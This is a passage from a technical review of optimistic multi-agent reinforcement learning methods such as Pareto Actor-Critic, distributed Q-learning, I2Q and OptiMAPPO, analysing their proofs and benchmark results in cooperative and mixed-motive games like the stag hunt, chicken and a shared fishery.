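The last row contains the Nash values for the equilibrium at (A, A). The operator undervalues B because it assumes that an agent that hunts hare once will do so forever. The algorithm reaches the right values, but only after the actor has settled on A. The actor will do so in this game because A has the highest value in every row, but the proof does not establish that the actor settles on the right action in general.

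The theorem also requires a finite set of observations and infinitely many visits to every combination of observation and joint action. Tan and colleagues use their up-or-down scheme to justify treating the actions as finite, but the observations include quantities that vary continuously, such as training loss, delay and energy use. Three companies have 531,441 joint actions. At 35 rounds per episode, trying each once would take more than 15,000 episodes, even if the observation never changed.

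A corollary extends the result to any value of τ, the weight that makes the critic treat high and low targets differently. But when targets vary, the fixed point depends on τ, so it cannot be the Nash value for every τ. Tan and colleagues also cite reward curves that level off in training as support for the theorem. The curves are evidence that learning stabilised, but they would look the same if the critics had converged to values that don't match any equilibrium.

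## How well has it worked where agents share interests?

Maximising over other agents' joint actions worked well in the first experiments, although they covered only a few small tasks. Christianos and colleagues compared Pareto Actor-Critic with seven other algorithms, including MAPPO and MAA2C, another actor-critic method with a centralised critic, using five random seeds. Pareto Actor-Critic found the best joint action in the Penalty game (worth 10) and in the Climbing game with both two and three agents (worth 11). It also ended with higher returns than the other algorithms in two grid games, Boulder Push and level-based foraging.

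Adding a third agent makes the Climbing game considerably harder for a learner that averages over its partners' actions. Action A earns 11 only if every agent plays it. One random partner plays A a third of the time, but two random partners both play it only a ninth of the time. The conjectured value of A, which assumes the partners choose the best joint action, is 11 in both versions.

### Paying for failed attempts

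In Boulder Push, agents move around a grid and push a boulder towards a target. *Pareto Actor-Critic* introduced the game, and *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later used it for four of its 21 test tasks. The boulder moves only if all agents stand next to it and push in the same direction at the same time step. The agents receive a reward for moving it forward and a small penalty if only some of them push.

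Pareto Actor-Critic's returns in this game were negative early in training, because the agents kept trying to push before they had learned to do it together. An averaging learner would stop pushing, but an optimistic agent that has experienced a joint push keeps valuing its own push by that reward. Its partner does the same, and eventually they push together often enough for their returns to become positive.

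The early losses are only weak evidence that the conjecture is responsible for the success, because an algorithm that merely explored more would also push alone and incur losses. If the conjecture is responsible, the probability of pushing should rise while returns are still negative, whereas exploration alone would give the agents no reason to push more often.

Foraging poses the same problem with a larger penalty, 0.6 for each failed attempt to collect an item. Suppose a joint success earns an agent 1. If its partner helps with probability q, an attempt earns q − 0.6(1 − q) on average, which is positive only if q is above 0.375. A partner already next to the item that picks one of the game's six actions at random helps with probability 1/6, so the agent loses 0.33 per attempt on average. Early in training the partner is often somewhere else, which makes the average loss larger. Most of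 the methods never scored clearly above zero in the two-agent task.

### Why Friend-Q alternated and the actor-critic settled

Friend-Q makes the same assumption about partners, but it has no policy network and plays its part of the joint action with the highest Q-value. In the Penalty game, Christianos and colleagues found that Friend-Q's payoff alternated between 10 and −100, while Pareto Actor-Critic's settled at 10.

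Friend-Q's agents go in and out of coordination because (A, C) and (C, A) are tied. Tiny changes in the estimates of an agent's critic can switch that agent between A and C, and the two agents can switch at different moments.

Christianos and colleagues credit the policy network with preventing this, but do not derive the explanation. Part of the reason is that a softmax policy changes only a little in response to a small difference in value. When A and C are equally likely, a lead of 0.001 for A gives a gradient of 0.25 × 0.001 = 0.00025 on A's logit. With a learning rate of 1, A's probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.5001. Once A's probability has reached 0.99, p(1 − p) is 0.0099, so a lead of 0.01 for C produces a gradient of about 0.0001 in the other direction. Most of the noise that makes Friend-Q switch therefore has little effect on the actor.

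But this inertia would also keep two agents at (A, A), where each step gives them −100. The conjectured value of A stays at 10 there because it is calculated as if the partner will switch to C. The policy network can therefore explain why the agents stopped alternating, but not why they settled at 10. If each agent had settled on A or C by an independent coin toss, each run would have had a 1/2 chance of ending at −100, and the chance of all five runs avoiding this would have been 1/32. Something probably helped the agents to coordinate, perhaps the experience that their critics shared. Repeated penalties at (A, A) may also have lowered the network's estimates for similar joint actions, so that A no longer had the highest value and one agent switched before the other.

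Claus and Boutilier's Combined rule, which mixes the optimistic value with the partner's observed behaviour, reached a payoff of 10 every time without a policy network, though the penalty was milder. Testing one Friend-Q learner with a slowly changing policy and another that shares its critic with its partner would show how much each feature contributes.

In the Climbing game the policy network should matter less. The best joint action is unique, so Friend-Q with accurate values would also choose it.

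### The 21 smallest games

Optimism rarely made a difference when the games weren't selected for their penalties. Christianos and colleagues also tested the methods on all 21 no-conflict games with two agents, two actions each and strict rankings. Of these games, 15 have only one equilibrium, and the methods' results differed in only three.

These numbers can be checked by hand. If (A, A) is the outcome both agents like best, each agent can rank the other three outcomes in six ways. That gives 36 games, or 21 if games that differ only in how the agents are numbered count once. (A, A) is always an equilibrium. In 15 of the 21 games, at least one agent does better with A whatever its partner does. That agent learns to play A, which gives its partner a reason to play A too, so even averaging learners reach the best outcome.

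In the other six games, (B, B) is also an equilibrium, because each agent prefers it to playing A alone. Three rankings include this preference. The table gives the payoffs as ranks, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst, along with each action's average payoff against a partner that picks at random.

| Agent plays A alone | Agent plays B alone | Both play B | Average for A | Average for B |
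|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

An agent whose payoffs follow the last row favours A from the start, which leads its partner to favour A too. In the other three games, both agents have payoffs from the first two rows, so both are indifferent at the start and the equilibrium that averaging learners reach depends on chance. These are probably the three games in which the methods' results differed. Under the conjecture, A has a value of 4 and B at most 3 in all 21 games, so an agent with accurate values always prefers A.

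The stag hunt is one of the three games, and lowering its payoff for waiting alone from 1 to 0 turns the initial indifference into a preference for B. The size of the penalties therefore matters as well as the ranking of the payoffs. With more actions per agent, a good joint action can look bad on average in more ways. Still, in most of these games an ordinary learner does not need optimism.

### What the original tests leave open

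The tests of exhaustive search used small grids and few agents, so they are weak evidence of how it performs with larger teams. Five seeds are also too few to rule out frequent failures, since an algorithm that fails 20% of the time would still succeed in all five runs with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about a third. Christianos and colleagues also searched for good settings and used different exploration schedules in the Climbing and Penalty games, so the method may need tuning to work as well on a new task.

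Most importantly, the tasks combine a high reward for coordination with a penalty for failed attempts. Such tasks are a sensible test of a remedy for relative overgeneralisation, but they provide little evidence about tasks without such penalties, where ordinary methods may already do nearly as well as possible. In the two-agent foraging task of *Coordination Matters* (2026), where the agents see the whole grid, MAPPO had a return of 0.984 and IQL, in which each agent runs Q-learning independently, had 0.994, so an optimistic algorithm could hardly improve on them.

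The same experiment shows that an algorithm can earn a high return while coordinating poorly. MAPPO's rate of failed collection attempts was 0.532, compared with 0.188 for IQL. If these rates are shares of all attempts, MAPPO failed 1.14 times for every success and IQL 0.23 times. A penalty of 0.6 per failure would then reduce the return by 0.68 per success for MAPPO and 0.14 for IQL, although both algorithms would presumably behave differently under such a penalty. QMIX had few failed attempts in some settings but completed the task poorly. A low failure rate can therefore also mean that agents have stopped trying, so a test of optimism needs to report both attempts and returns.

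### Later comparisons

No one appears to have independently rerun Pareto Actor-Critic on tasks with shared interests, so it is unknown whether its advantage would hold against the strongest current methods. The broadest recent comparison, *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025), leaves it out. That paper tested 11 algorithms on cooperative tasks that included foraging, warehouse robots and a game in which two agents must push a large box together. It found that many algorithms with leading results on StarCraft and simulated football can do worse than standard baselines on such tasks. Good results on one family of tasks are therefore a poor guide to results on another, including for Pareto Actor-Critic.

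Agents Lab's *EPyMARL 2.0* lists the algorithm, under the name PAC, in a public library of multi-agent methods, so a lack of code is not the obstacle. Papadopoulos and colleagues built their own software on EPyMARL, but they chose algorithms mainly for their wide use as baselines, leading results elsewhere or exploration methods.

A later paper, *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025), uses almost the same tasks but reduces the penalty for failed cooperation that makes them difficult, from 0.1 to 0.015 in foraging and from 0.1 to 0.02 in Boulder Push. It also alters the Climbing and Penalty payoffs. If success earns 1, a penalty of 0.1 makes an attempt worthwhile once the partner helps 9% of the time, and a penalty of 0.015 lowers this threshold to 1.5%. The paper aims to make ordinary policy gradients more reliable when they already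 point towards the best outcome, but with the original payoffs they initially point away from it in most of these games. These changes support Christianos and colleagues' diagnosis of why ordinary methods fail, but they do not test their remedy.

Other researchers have made progress on the same problem without this form of optimism. Tao and colleagues tested their method of learning in rounds on a hunting game with eight agents, in which at least two must cooperate to capture a prey. They varied the penalty for a lone capture from 0 to 5. All the methods did well without a penalty, but as it grew, existing methods avoided captures and their returns fell to about zero. Weighted QMIX did well only with moderate penalties, and ResQ's results fluctuated widely. Tao and colleagues' method performed best at every penalty. It would be a stronger baseline for Pareto Actor-Critic than MAPPO is, and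 eight agents are more than exhaustive search can easily handle.

*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina et al., 2026) measured how often learners in the stag hunt reach the better equilibrium from different starting policies. The ordinary policy gradient reached it from 27.0% of starting points. Meta-MAPG, which accounts for how an agent's behaviour affects its partners' learning, reached it from 42.6%. The exact gradient under the conjecture would reach it from any starting point at which both agents sometimes play each action, because hunting stag always has the higher conjectured value. This last result is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes a critic that already has the correct value for a joint stag hunt.

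Agents can also coordinate by reading each other's policies. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), the policies are computer programs. In one run of the Climbing game, both final programs always play the action that leads to a reward of 11, and comments in the code describe this as the best response to a partner committed to the same action. An agent that can read such a commitment does not need to guess optimistically what its partner will do, although a single run cannot show how reliably the method works.

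Le and Ta (2025) argue in *Toward Finding Strong Pareto Optimal Policies in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that any algorithm in which each agent maximises only its own return can end at a suboptimal outcome, even with cooperative rewards, and that agents must also consider each other's rewards. Suppose agent 1 receives 1 wherever it stands, but agent 2 can reach its goal only if agent 1 moves out of the way. Agent 1 has no reason to move, even if it is optimistic about what agent 2 will do. This does not contradict the results for no-conflict games, because more joint policies are optimal for agent 1 than for agent 2, so the example does not satisfy Christianos and colleagues' condition. But it shows that agents can fail the condition even when their goals don't clash, because one of them is indifferent. In grid games, Le and Ta's method, which combines the gradients of all agents'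 rewards, reached better policies than the methods they compared it with.

The most direct later evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, who compared their variant of Pareto Actor-Critic with other algorithms in a setting where companies' interests partly compete. They did not include the original algorithm in the comparison. With three companies and five runs, the variant's total reward was 245.27, compared with 229.78 for MAPPO and 232.4 for RSM-MASAC, a newer actor-critic method. The lead over MAPPO is 15.5, and the reported spreads are 24.48 and 23.54. If these are standard deviations across the five runs, the standard error of the difference is √((24.48² + 23.54²)/5) = 15.2, about as large as the lead. With so few runs, the lead could easily be due to chance.

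## Can an agent be optimistic without seeing the others' actions?

A joint Q-function needs the other agents' actions as inputs, at least during training, and these are sometimes unavailable. In *I2Q*, Jiang and Lu give the example of vehicles or robots that belong to different companies. Each agent then learns only from the states, its own actions and the rewards. It can still be optimistic if it gives good results more weight than bad ones. A good result shows what an action can achieve with the right partners, whereas a bad one may be due to partners who have not yet learned to cooperate.

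### Keeping the best result

The simplest method of this kind is distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller (2000) introduced in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*. Each agent keeps one value for each of its own actions in each state. After taking action aᵢ in state s, receiving reward r and reaching state s′, it sets

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← max[Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), r + γ max Qᵢ(s′, aᵢ′)],

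where the inner maximum runs over its own next actions. The value can rise but never fall. In a one-state game, it is the highest reward the agent has ever received for that action. In the Climbing game, agent 1 receives 11, −30 or 0 after playing A, and it remembers the 11. It ends up with values of 11, 7 and 6, which are the row maxima, although it has never seen its partner's actions.

The same thing happens in games with many states, provided that rewards and transitions are deterministic. Let Q be the joint Q-function under the best joint play, and let every estimate start below the value it should reach. The estimate for aᵢ can never rise too high, because each target combines a reward that some joint action really paid with a next-state value that is not too high either. If the agents keep trying every joint action in every state, the estimate can't stay too low, because the most helpful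 reply will come up again and again and push it upwards. The result is

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = max Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), where the maximum runs over a₋ᵢ.

The starting values matter because an estimate that starts too high never comes down. The equality holds even without shared rewards. In the stag hunt, each agent would remember 4 for A and 3 for B, just as under the conjecture. Shared interests are needed only to make these values a good basis for choosing actions.

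This method needs no search and very little memory, but as with a joint critic, the agents have to try the best joint action before they can learn its value.

### Ties

In the Penalty game, each agent stores a value of 10 for both A and C, so the agents cannot work out how to coordinate from the values alone. In distributed Q-learning, each agent therefore also stores a chosen action for each state. It replaces this action only when its highest value in that state goes up, and it then stores the action it has just taken.

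Suppose all values start at 0 and the agents play (A, C). Both agents' highest values rise from 0 to 10, so agent 1 stores A and agent 2 stores C. If they later play (C, A), agent 1's value for C also rises to 10, but its highest value is still 10, so it keeps A. Agent 2 keeps C for the same reason. The agents can coordinate without communicating because they both took part in the round that first gave a reward of 10.

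When agents share rewards and start with the same values, their highest values always rise at the same time, so their stored actions come from a joint action they played. The rule also works in one-state no-conflict games where the agents' rewards differ. The first optimal joint action they play in such a game gives every agent its highest possible payoff, so no later reward can exceed it.

Jiang and Lu instead break ties by adding a small random bonus to the reward for each pair of successive states. The bonuses stay fixed throughout training. If no bonus exceeds (1 − γ)ε, the agents lose at most ε in return by following the altered rewards. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, each bonus is at most 0.01. All agents must use the same bonuses, which requires some agreement beforehand. The bonus also can't separate two joint actions that lead to the same next state. If (A, C) and (C, A) both end the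 Penalty game in the same state, they receive the same bonus and remain tied.

### Lucky rewards

Suppose that (B, B) in the Climbing game gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of always giving 7. The average is still 7, so (A, A), which gives 11, is still the best joint action. But once an agent using distributed Q-learning has received 14 for playing B, it values B at 14 forever, because its update rule never lowers a value. The chance of receiving 14 at least once in five rounds of (B, B) is 97%. Both agents then choose B and receive 7 on average, 4 less than they would from (A, A).

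A joint critic avoids this error because it has a separate entry for (B, B), where the 14s and 0s average to 7. The agent takes the maximum only after this averaging, so it values B at 7 and A at 11. An agent that cannot see its partner's action cannot separate its rewards by joint action. If it plays B and receives 0, its partner may have chosen C, or both may have played B and the coin toss gave 0. Distributed Q-learning takes the maximum over both the partner's actions and the coin toss, as if a helpful partner could choose both.

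Random rewards do not always make agents choose the wrong action. If (B, B) gave a reward of either 10 or 4 at random, each agent would overvalue B at 10 but still prefer A. The choice depends on the highest reward that chance can produce. Normally distributed noise sets no upper limit on the reward, so the values keep rising, and an action can look better simply because the agent has tried it more often.

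Random transitions cause the same problem, because the agent values an action by the best state that has happened to follow it. *Logical Team Q-learning* (2020) notes that distributed Q-learning is guaranteed to find an optimal policy in deterministic problems where values are stored in a table, but performs very poorly in stochastic problems. Matignon and colleagues list randomness as one of five reasons why independent learners fail to coordinate.

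### Forgiving some bad results

Two older methods try to limit the damage by giving bad results some weight. Hysteretic Q-learning, which dates from 2007, uses two learning rates. Let δ be the difference between the target and the current estimate:

δ = r + γ max Qᵢ(s′, aᵢ′) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ).

The agent adds αδ to its estimate if δ is positive and λαδ if δ is negative, with λ between 0 and 1. Jiang, Su and Lu (2024) explain in *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that λ = 0 gives distributed Q-learning. At λ = 1, the method is ordinary Q-learning.

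For a small α, the estimate settles where the upward and downward changes balance. Tan and colleagues' critic, which weights squared errors by τ or 1 − τ, settles at the same point if τ = 1/(1 + λ). The table shows agent 1's estimates in the Climbing game with the random payoff, when its partner still picks at random.

| λ | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
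| 1 (ordinary Q-learning) | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 | C |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 5.0 | C |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 5.4 | A |
| 0.05 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 5.7 | B |
| 0 (distributed Q-learning) | 11 | 14 | 6 | B |

If λ is too high, the agent avoids A because of the penalties, and if λ is too low, the agent is misled by the occasional reward of 14. Both agents rank A first only when λ is between about 0.07 and 0.14. This range depends on payoffs that the agents don't know in advance, so they would have to find a suitable λ by trial and error.

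In lenient learning, an agent skips fewer negative updates as it gains experience. In a common version, it skips a negative update with probability 1 − e^(−κT), where κ is a constant and T is a temperature for that state and action. T falls a little each time the agent takes the action. With κ = 1, the agent skips 99% of negative updates at T = 5, 63% at T = 1 and 10% at T = 0.1. On average, skipping a share of the negative updates has the same effect as using a smaller λ, so a lenient agent gradually moves from the bottom row of the table to the top.

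The separate temperatures can help with the lucky 14. At first both agents prefer B, so they play it often and its temperature falls quickly. As they start counting the 0s, B's value drops towards 7. A's temperature is still high because the agents have rarely played it, so they forgive most of its penalties and its value stays near 11. Both then have a reason to switch to A, but they must do so before A's temperature falls too far, since a few unforgiven penalties of −30 would make A look bad again. The result therefore depends on how fast the temperatures fall.

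### Telling partners apart from chance

Jiang and Lu developed a more systematic approach, called ideal independent Q-learning (I2Q). Each agent uses the transition probabilities it would face if the others always gave the most helpful reply to its action. These "ideal" probabilities do not change as the others learn, so ordinary Q-learning on them converges. Jiang and Lu prove that the resulting values equal the maximum of the joint Q-function over the others' actions, even if transitions are random. The agents therefore find the optimal joint policy if there is only one.

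The difficulty is working out the ideal transitions without seeing the other agents' actions. I2Q does this by learning values for pairs of states, where Qˢˢ(s, s′) is the value of moving from s to s′ and acting optimally afterwards. All agents see the same states and receive the same rewards, so they can each learn the same values. To evaluate its action aᵢ, an agent picks the state with the highest Qˢˢ among those that have followed aᵢ. Suppose each joint action in the Climbing game leads to its own state. Agent 1 has seen A lead to states with rewards of 11, −30 and 0, so it picks the first and values A at 11.

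This gives the same answer as distributed Q-learning, but the estimates can also fall, so a chance overestimate by a neural network need not last. In large problems, a second network predicts the best next state. Its training rewards a high Qˢˢ and penalises predictions that are far from states the agent has seen.

Picking the best next state is safe only when transitions are deterministic. Otherwise, the agent may pick a state that its partners could not have reached on purpose. *Estimating Q(s,s') with Deep Deterministic Dynamics Gradients* (2020), which introduced these state-to-state values, tested them in an environment where the agent sometimes slipped into an unintended state. The more often it slipped, the more the values were overestimated. Even when every move was random, the learned values resembled those for an environment without slipping.

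Jiang and Lu prove a bound on this error. If p is the probability of reaching the assumed next state when the partners give the most helpful reply, the error is at most

Δr/(1 − γ) × (1 − p)/(1 − γp),

evaluated at the worst state and action, where Δr is the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards. The first factor is the full range of possible returns. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, the second factor is 0.53, so the bound allows an error of more than half that range. It falls to 0.09 at p = 0.99. The bound is therefore useful only when transitions are almost deterministic.

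In their first experiment, Jiang and Lu generated 100 random two-agent games for each length from three to six stages, and trained the agents on each game with four random seeds. I2Q clearly outperformed independent Q-learning, which did not converge to the optimal policies. These games suit the theory because their payoffs are fixed and exact ties between random payoffs are very unlikely.

The same researchers later addressed random transitions directly. Jiang and Lu (2025), in *Best Possible Q-Learning*, prove convergence to the optimal joint policy when only one exists. Jiang and colleagues give the update as

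Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← max[Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), E(r + γ max Qᵢ(s′, aᵢ′))],

where E is the average over what chance might do while the partners' policies stay fixed. The agent repeats this for different partner policies and keeps the highest average. In the Climbing game with the random payoff, a partner that always plays B gives agent 1 an average of 7 for B, and no other partner policy gives it more. A partner that always plays A gives it 11 for A. The agent thus averages before it maximises, as a joint critic does.

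To compute this average from experience, the agent needs a long enough stretch in which its partners don't change. If it averages only five rounds of (B, B), there is a 19% chance that the average exceeds 11 and the update preserves the mistake. With 20 rounds, the chance is 0.6%. According to Jiang and colleagues, the neural-network version keeps experience from all these stretches in one store, because separate stores would require too much data, and relies on changes in the stored data to represent different partner policies. An average over this data can mix the effects of chance with those of several partner policies, a case the proof doesn't cover.

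### Clipping the policy gradient

Zhao and colleagues brought this kind of optimism to policy gradients. MAPPO makes an action less probable if its advantage is negative. Their algorithm, OptiMAPPO, changes only this step, by setting negative advantages to zero. A bad result therefore never directly lowers an action's probability, although the probability can still fall when other actions become more likely.

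In the stag hunt, clipping reverses the direction of the first update. At p = 0.5, agent 1 receives 2.25 on average, so the four joint actions (A, A), (A, B), (B, A) and (B, B) have advantages of 1.75, −2.25, 0.75 and −0.25 for agent 1. Without clipping, A's average advantage is −0.25 and B's is 0.25, so the agent moves towards B. With clipping, A's is 0.875 and B's is 0.375, so it moves towards A.

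Zhao and colleagues tested the algorithm on repeated matrix games of 25 rounds. Dividing the returns by 25 gives these rewards per round:

| Game | MAPPO | HAPPO | HATRPO | OptiMAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 7 | 7 | 6 | 11 |
| Penalty game, no penalty | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Penalty game, penalties from −25 to −100 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

HAPPO and HATRPO are related policy-gradient methods in which agents update one after another. Two methods that encourage exploration, MAVEN and a version of MAPPO with noisy advantages, earned 7 in Climbing and 2 in the Penalty game with penalties. More exploration was therefore not enough, at least with these two methods.

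Clipping alone may not explain the success, because its effect depends on the critic's baseline. In the Penalty game with a penalty of −100, two uniformly random agents earn −19.8 on average. Against that baseline, even a reward of 0 gives a positive advantage. The average clipped advantage is 16.5 for A and C but 20.4 for B, so the first update favours B, the cautious action. If the critic's estimate is still 0, the averages are 3.3 for A and C and 0.7 for B, so the update favours A and C. A critic that had not yet learned the low average reward could therefore have helped the agents find the reward of 10.

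Zhao and colleagues tested OptiMAPPO on 19 tasks. It beat strong baselines on 13 and matched them on the other six. In most tasks, the agents either controlled the joints of a single simulated robot or played *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In one robot task, 17 agents had to make a humanoid stand up, and OptiMAPPO learned much more steadily than the baselines. It was slower at first on the robot tasks, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the information it discards.

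These results show that optimism can work in much larger tasks than the matrix games, without a joint Q-function or a search over joint actions. They are weaker evidence that relative overgeneralisation was the obstacle in those tasks, since Zhao and colleagues only speculate that subtle forms of it explain the gaps in *Overcooked*. They also prove that an optimal policy is a fixed point of the clipped update, so the update does not move agents away from such a policy once they reach it, but the proof does not show that they will reach one.

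Optimism did less well when Zhao and colleagues tested hysteretic Q-learning with neural networks in *Overcooked*. In the two tasks they examined in detail, the most optimistic setting had the highest estimated values but the worst performance. OptiMAPPO is less prone to this problem because its critic estimates the returns of the agents' current policies, and only the actor's update is optimistic.

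Luck can still mislead the actor. Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability between a certain reward of 8 and a gamble that pays 14 or 0 with equal probability, so its average reward is 7.5. The certain reward has an advantage of 0.5. The gamble's advantage is 6.5 or −7.5, but clipping replaces the −7.5 with 0, which makes the average 3.25. The agent therefore learns to gamble, even though the gamble pays 1 less on average. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that misleading random rewards can lead their method to a suboptimal policy. They suggest multiplying negative advantages by a number η between 0 and 1 instead of removing them, but they did not test this with random rewards. In a robot task without such rewards, performance improved as η got smaller.

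### Optimism as risk-seeking

An agent that prefers the gamble is risk-seeking. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive optimism from this attitude for games with shared rewards. They replace the ordinary average of a quantity X with the exponential average

(1/β) ln E[e^(βX)],

where β is positive. High values of X count for more than they do in an ordinary average, and the difference grows with β. As β approaches 0, the result approaches the ordinary average. As β grows without limit, it approaches the highest value that X can take.

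The same formula follows if the agent imagines better behaviour than it has seen. The agent chooses a hypothetical policy that maximises expected return minus 1/β times the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from actual behaviour. Tan and colleagues' generator makes the same tradeoff, with χ in place of 1/β. When β is large, the penalty for imagining more cooperation than the agent has seen is small.

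The stag hunt shows how the exponential average moves from averaging to full optimism. The formula applies to any payoffs, although Zhang and colleagues study only shared rewards. The table gives agent 1's values against a partner that picks actions at random.

| β | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (ordinary average) | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 2.51 |
| 0.28 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
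| 1 | 3.33 | 2.62 |
| 5 | 3.86 | 2.86 |
| Without limit (maximum) | 4.00 | 3.00 |

The agent switches to A at a β of about 0.28, but this threshold rises as the partner plays A less often. It is about 1.2 if the partner plays A 10% of the time, and about 2.3 at 1%. If the partner never plays A, no finite β is enough, because the agent can't give any weight to an action with zero probability. Zhang and colleagues prove a related result for deterministic joint policies, which are stationary points of the optimistic gradient exactly when they are Nash equilibria. Agents that have settled completely on an inferior equilibrium can therefore stay there, whereas under the full conjecture they would still favour the better action.

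Random transitions cause trouble for the decentralised algorithm but not for the general theory. In the general theory, the critic knows the joint action and takes an ordinary average over the possible next states. The exponential average applies only to the agents' actions, so agents do not mistake luck for cooperation. In the decentralised algorithm, each agent takes an exponential average of its own experience, which mixes its partners' choices with chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore derive this algorithm only for deterministic transitions. Random rewards would cause a similar problem. The exponential average of the gamble between 14 and 0 exceeds 11 once β is above about 0.215, so a more optimistic agent would prefer the gamble to a certain 11.

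Zhang and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, two agents each move around a ring of four positions, and they do best if both stay at position 2. If one strays to a neighbouring position, they receive −10. Staying at position 4 is a safer but worse equilibrium. When values were computed exactly, ordinary learners spent most of their time at position 4 and optimistic learners at position 2.

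In the second experiment, two agents learned from their own samples to keep a ball in the middle of a table that they tilt together. Over ten runs, the average return was 169.2 (standard deviation 1.6) with β = 0.04, 167.9 (2.0) with hysteretic Q-learning and 167.1 (4.1) with ordinary decentralised Q-learning. The standard error of the difference between the first two methods is about 0.8, so the lead of 1.3 could be due to chance, especially since β = 0.04 was the best of three settings. The average return rose with β across the three settings, as the theory would suggest, but the differences were small. The ring experiment shows more clearly that risk-seeking helps agents coordinate, though its agents did not have to estimate the values from experience.

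## What happens when the agents' interests conflict?

The optimistic conjecture works when the reply an agent expects also suits its partner. In a mixed-motive game, where interests partly agree and partly conflict, the partner may do better by choosing a different action. The table gives two such games, with payoffs from *Phi-Actor-Critic* (Lee, Lelli and colleagues, 2026). Bharadwaj and colleagues use the same payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma. C means cooperate, D means defect, and agent 1's action and payoff come first.

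| Joint action | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| C, D | 0, 5 | 1, 4 |
| D, C | 5, 0 | 4, 1 |
| D, D | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 earns more if agent 2 cooperates, whatever agent 1 does. Under the conjecture, cooperating is therefore worth 3 to agent 1 and defecting is worth 5, so it defects. Agent 2 makes the same calculation, so both defect and each gets 1 instead of the 5 it expected.

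Agents that averaged over their partner's actions, instead of assuming the best one, would also defect, because against a partner that cooperates with probability p, C earns 3p and D earns 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1. The optimistic conjecture does make agents overestimate their returns. If they play repeatedly with γ = 0.9, each critic's estimated return is 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, while the actual return is 10. With N = 5, the longer targets that Christianos and colleagues use against overestimation would lower the estimate to 19.8, but D's estimated value would still be 2 higher than C's.

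Repetition can give agents a reason to cooperate, because a partner can retaliate. Suppose agent 2 starts by cooperating and then copies agent 1's previous action. Agent 1's return is 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 if it always cooperates and 5 + 0.9 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 14 if it always defects. An optimistic agent still defects, because it assumes that its partner will keep cooperating after every defection.

In chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve (C) or drive on (D). Whichever action a driver chooses, they do best if the other swerves. Under the conjecture, swerving is therefore worth 3 and driving on is worth 4, so both drive on and get 0.

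Here the conjecture changes the agents' behaviour. If its partner swerves with probability p, an averaging agent expects 2p + 1 from swerving and 4p from driving on, so it prefers to swerve when p is below one half. Once one agent drives on more than half the time, the other learns to swerve, and they end with payoffs of 4 and 1. Optimistic agents keep crashing. Their critics learn the correct payoff of 0 for (D, D), but each agent discards that entry when it takes the maximum over its partner's actions. The crash is not a Nash equilibrium, since either driver could gain 1 by swerving.

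In both games, each agent's favourite outcome is Pareto-optimal, because any other outcome would be worse for that agent. But the agents have different favourites, and when each aims for its own, they reach (D, D), the only outcome in each game that is not Pareto-optimal. The no-conflict condition rules this out by requiring the agents to have the same favourites.

### Friend-Q in a shared fishery

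Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Friend-Q, which builds the same conjecture into its Q-values, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents could see the previous round's joint action, so they could in principle have learned to reciprocate. Friend-Q and independent Q-learning both learned to defect every time and earned a reward of 1 per round.

The second test was a fishery adapted from GovSim, a simulation for studying whether language-model agents can preserve a shared resource. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent requests between 0 and 50 tons. If the lake cannot meet all the requests, the simulation hands out the fish one ton at a time to randomly chosen agents until none are left. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses permanently. Otherwise the stock doubles, up to 100 tons.

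The agents can take 10 tons each from a full lake every month, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. Over 12 months, this gives each agent 120 tons. The Friend-Q agents requested about 42 tons each. The lake collapsed in the first month, and they caught 20 tons each on average.

An agent's best case is to take 50 tons while the other four take nothing. The lake would then refill, so the agent could expect 50 tons every month, or 600 over the year. But when all five agents act on this expectation, they request 250 tons from a lake that holds 100.

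The average request was probably below 50 because the agents had not finished learning. Five agents choosing among eight requests have 32,768 joint actions, and the fishery has 11 states, so a million training steps allow fewer than three visits per table entry on average. With less exploration, the average request fell to 28 tons, but the lake still lasted only 1.2 months.

Independent Q-learning agents requested 48 tons and also destroyed the lake in the first month, so overfishing can occur without optimism. An agent that learns from experience with greedy partners has reason to take a lot now, because they will leave nothing for later.

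### Maximising only over common actions

Bharadwaj and colleagues' alternative, Kant-Q, still maximises, but only over joint actions in which every agent does the same thing. It follows economist John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium, in which each agent takes the action it would want everyone to take. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves a choice between 3 for (C, C) and 1 for (D, D), so the agents cooperate. In chicken, both agents swerve because they get 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does.

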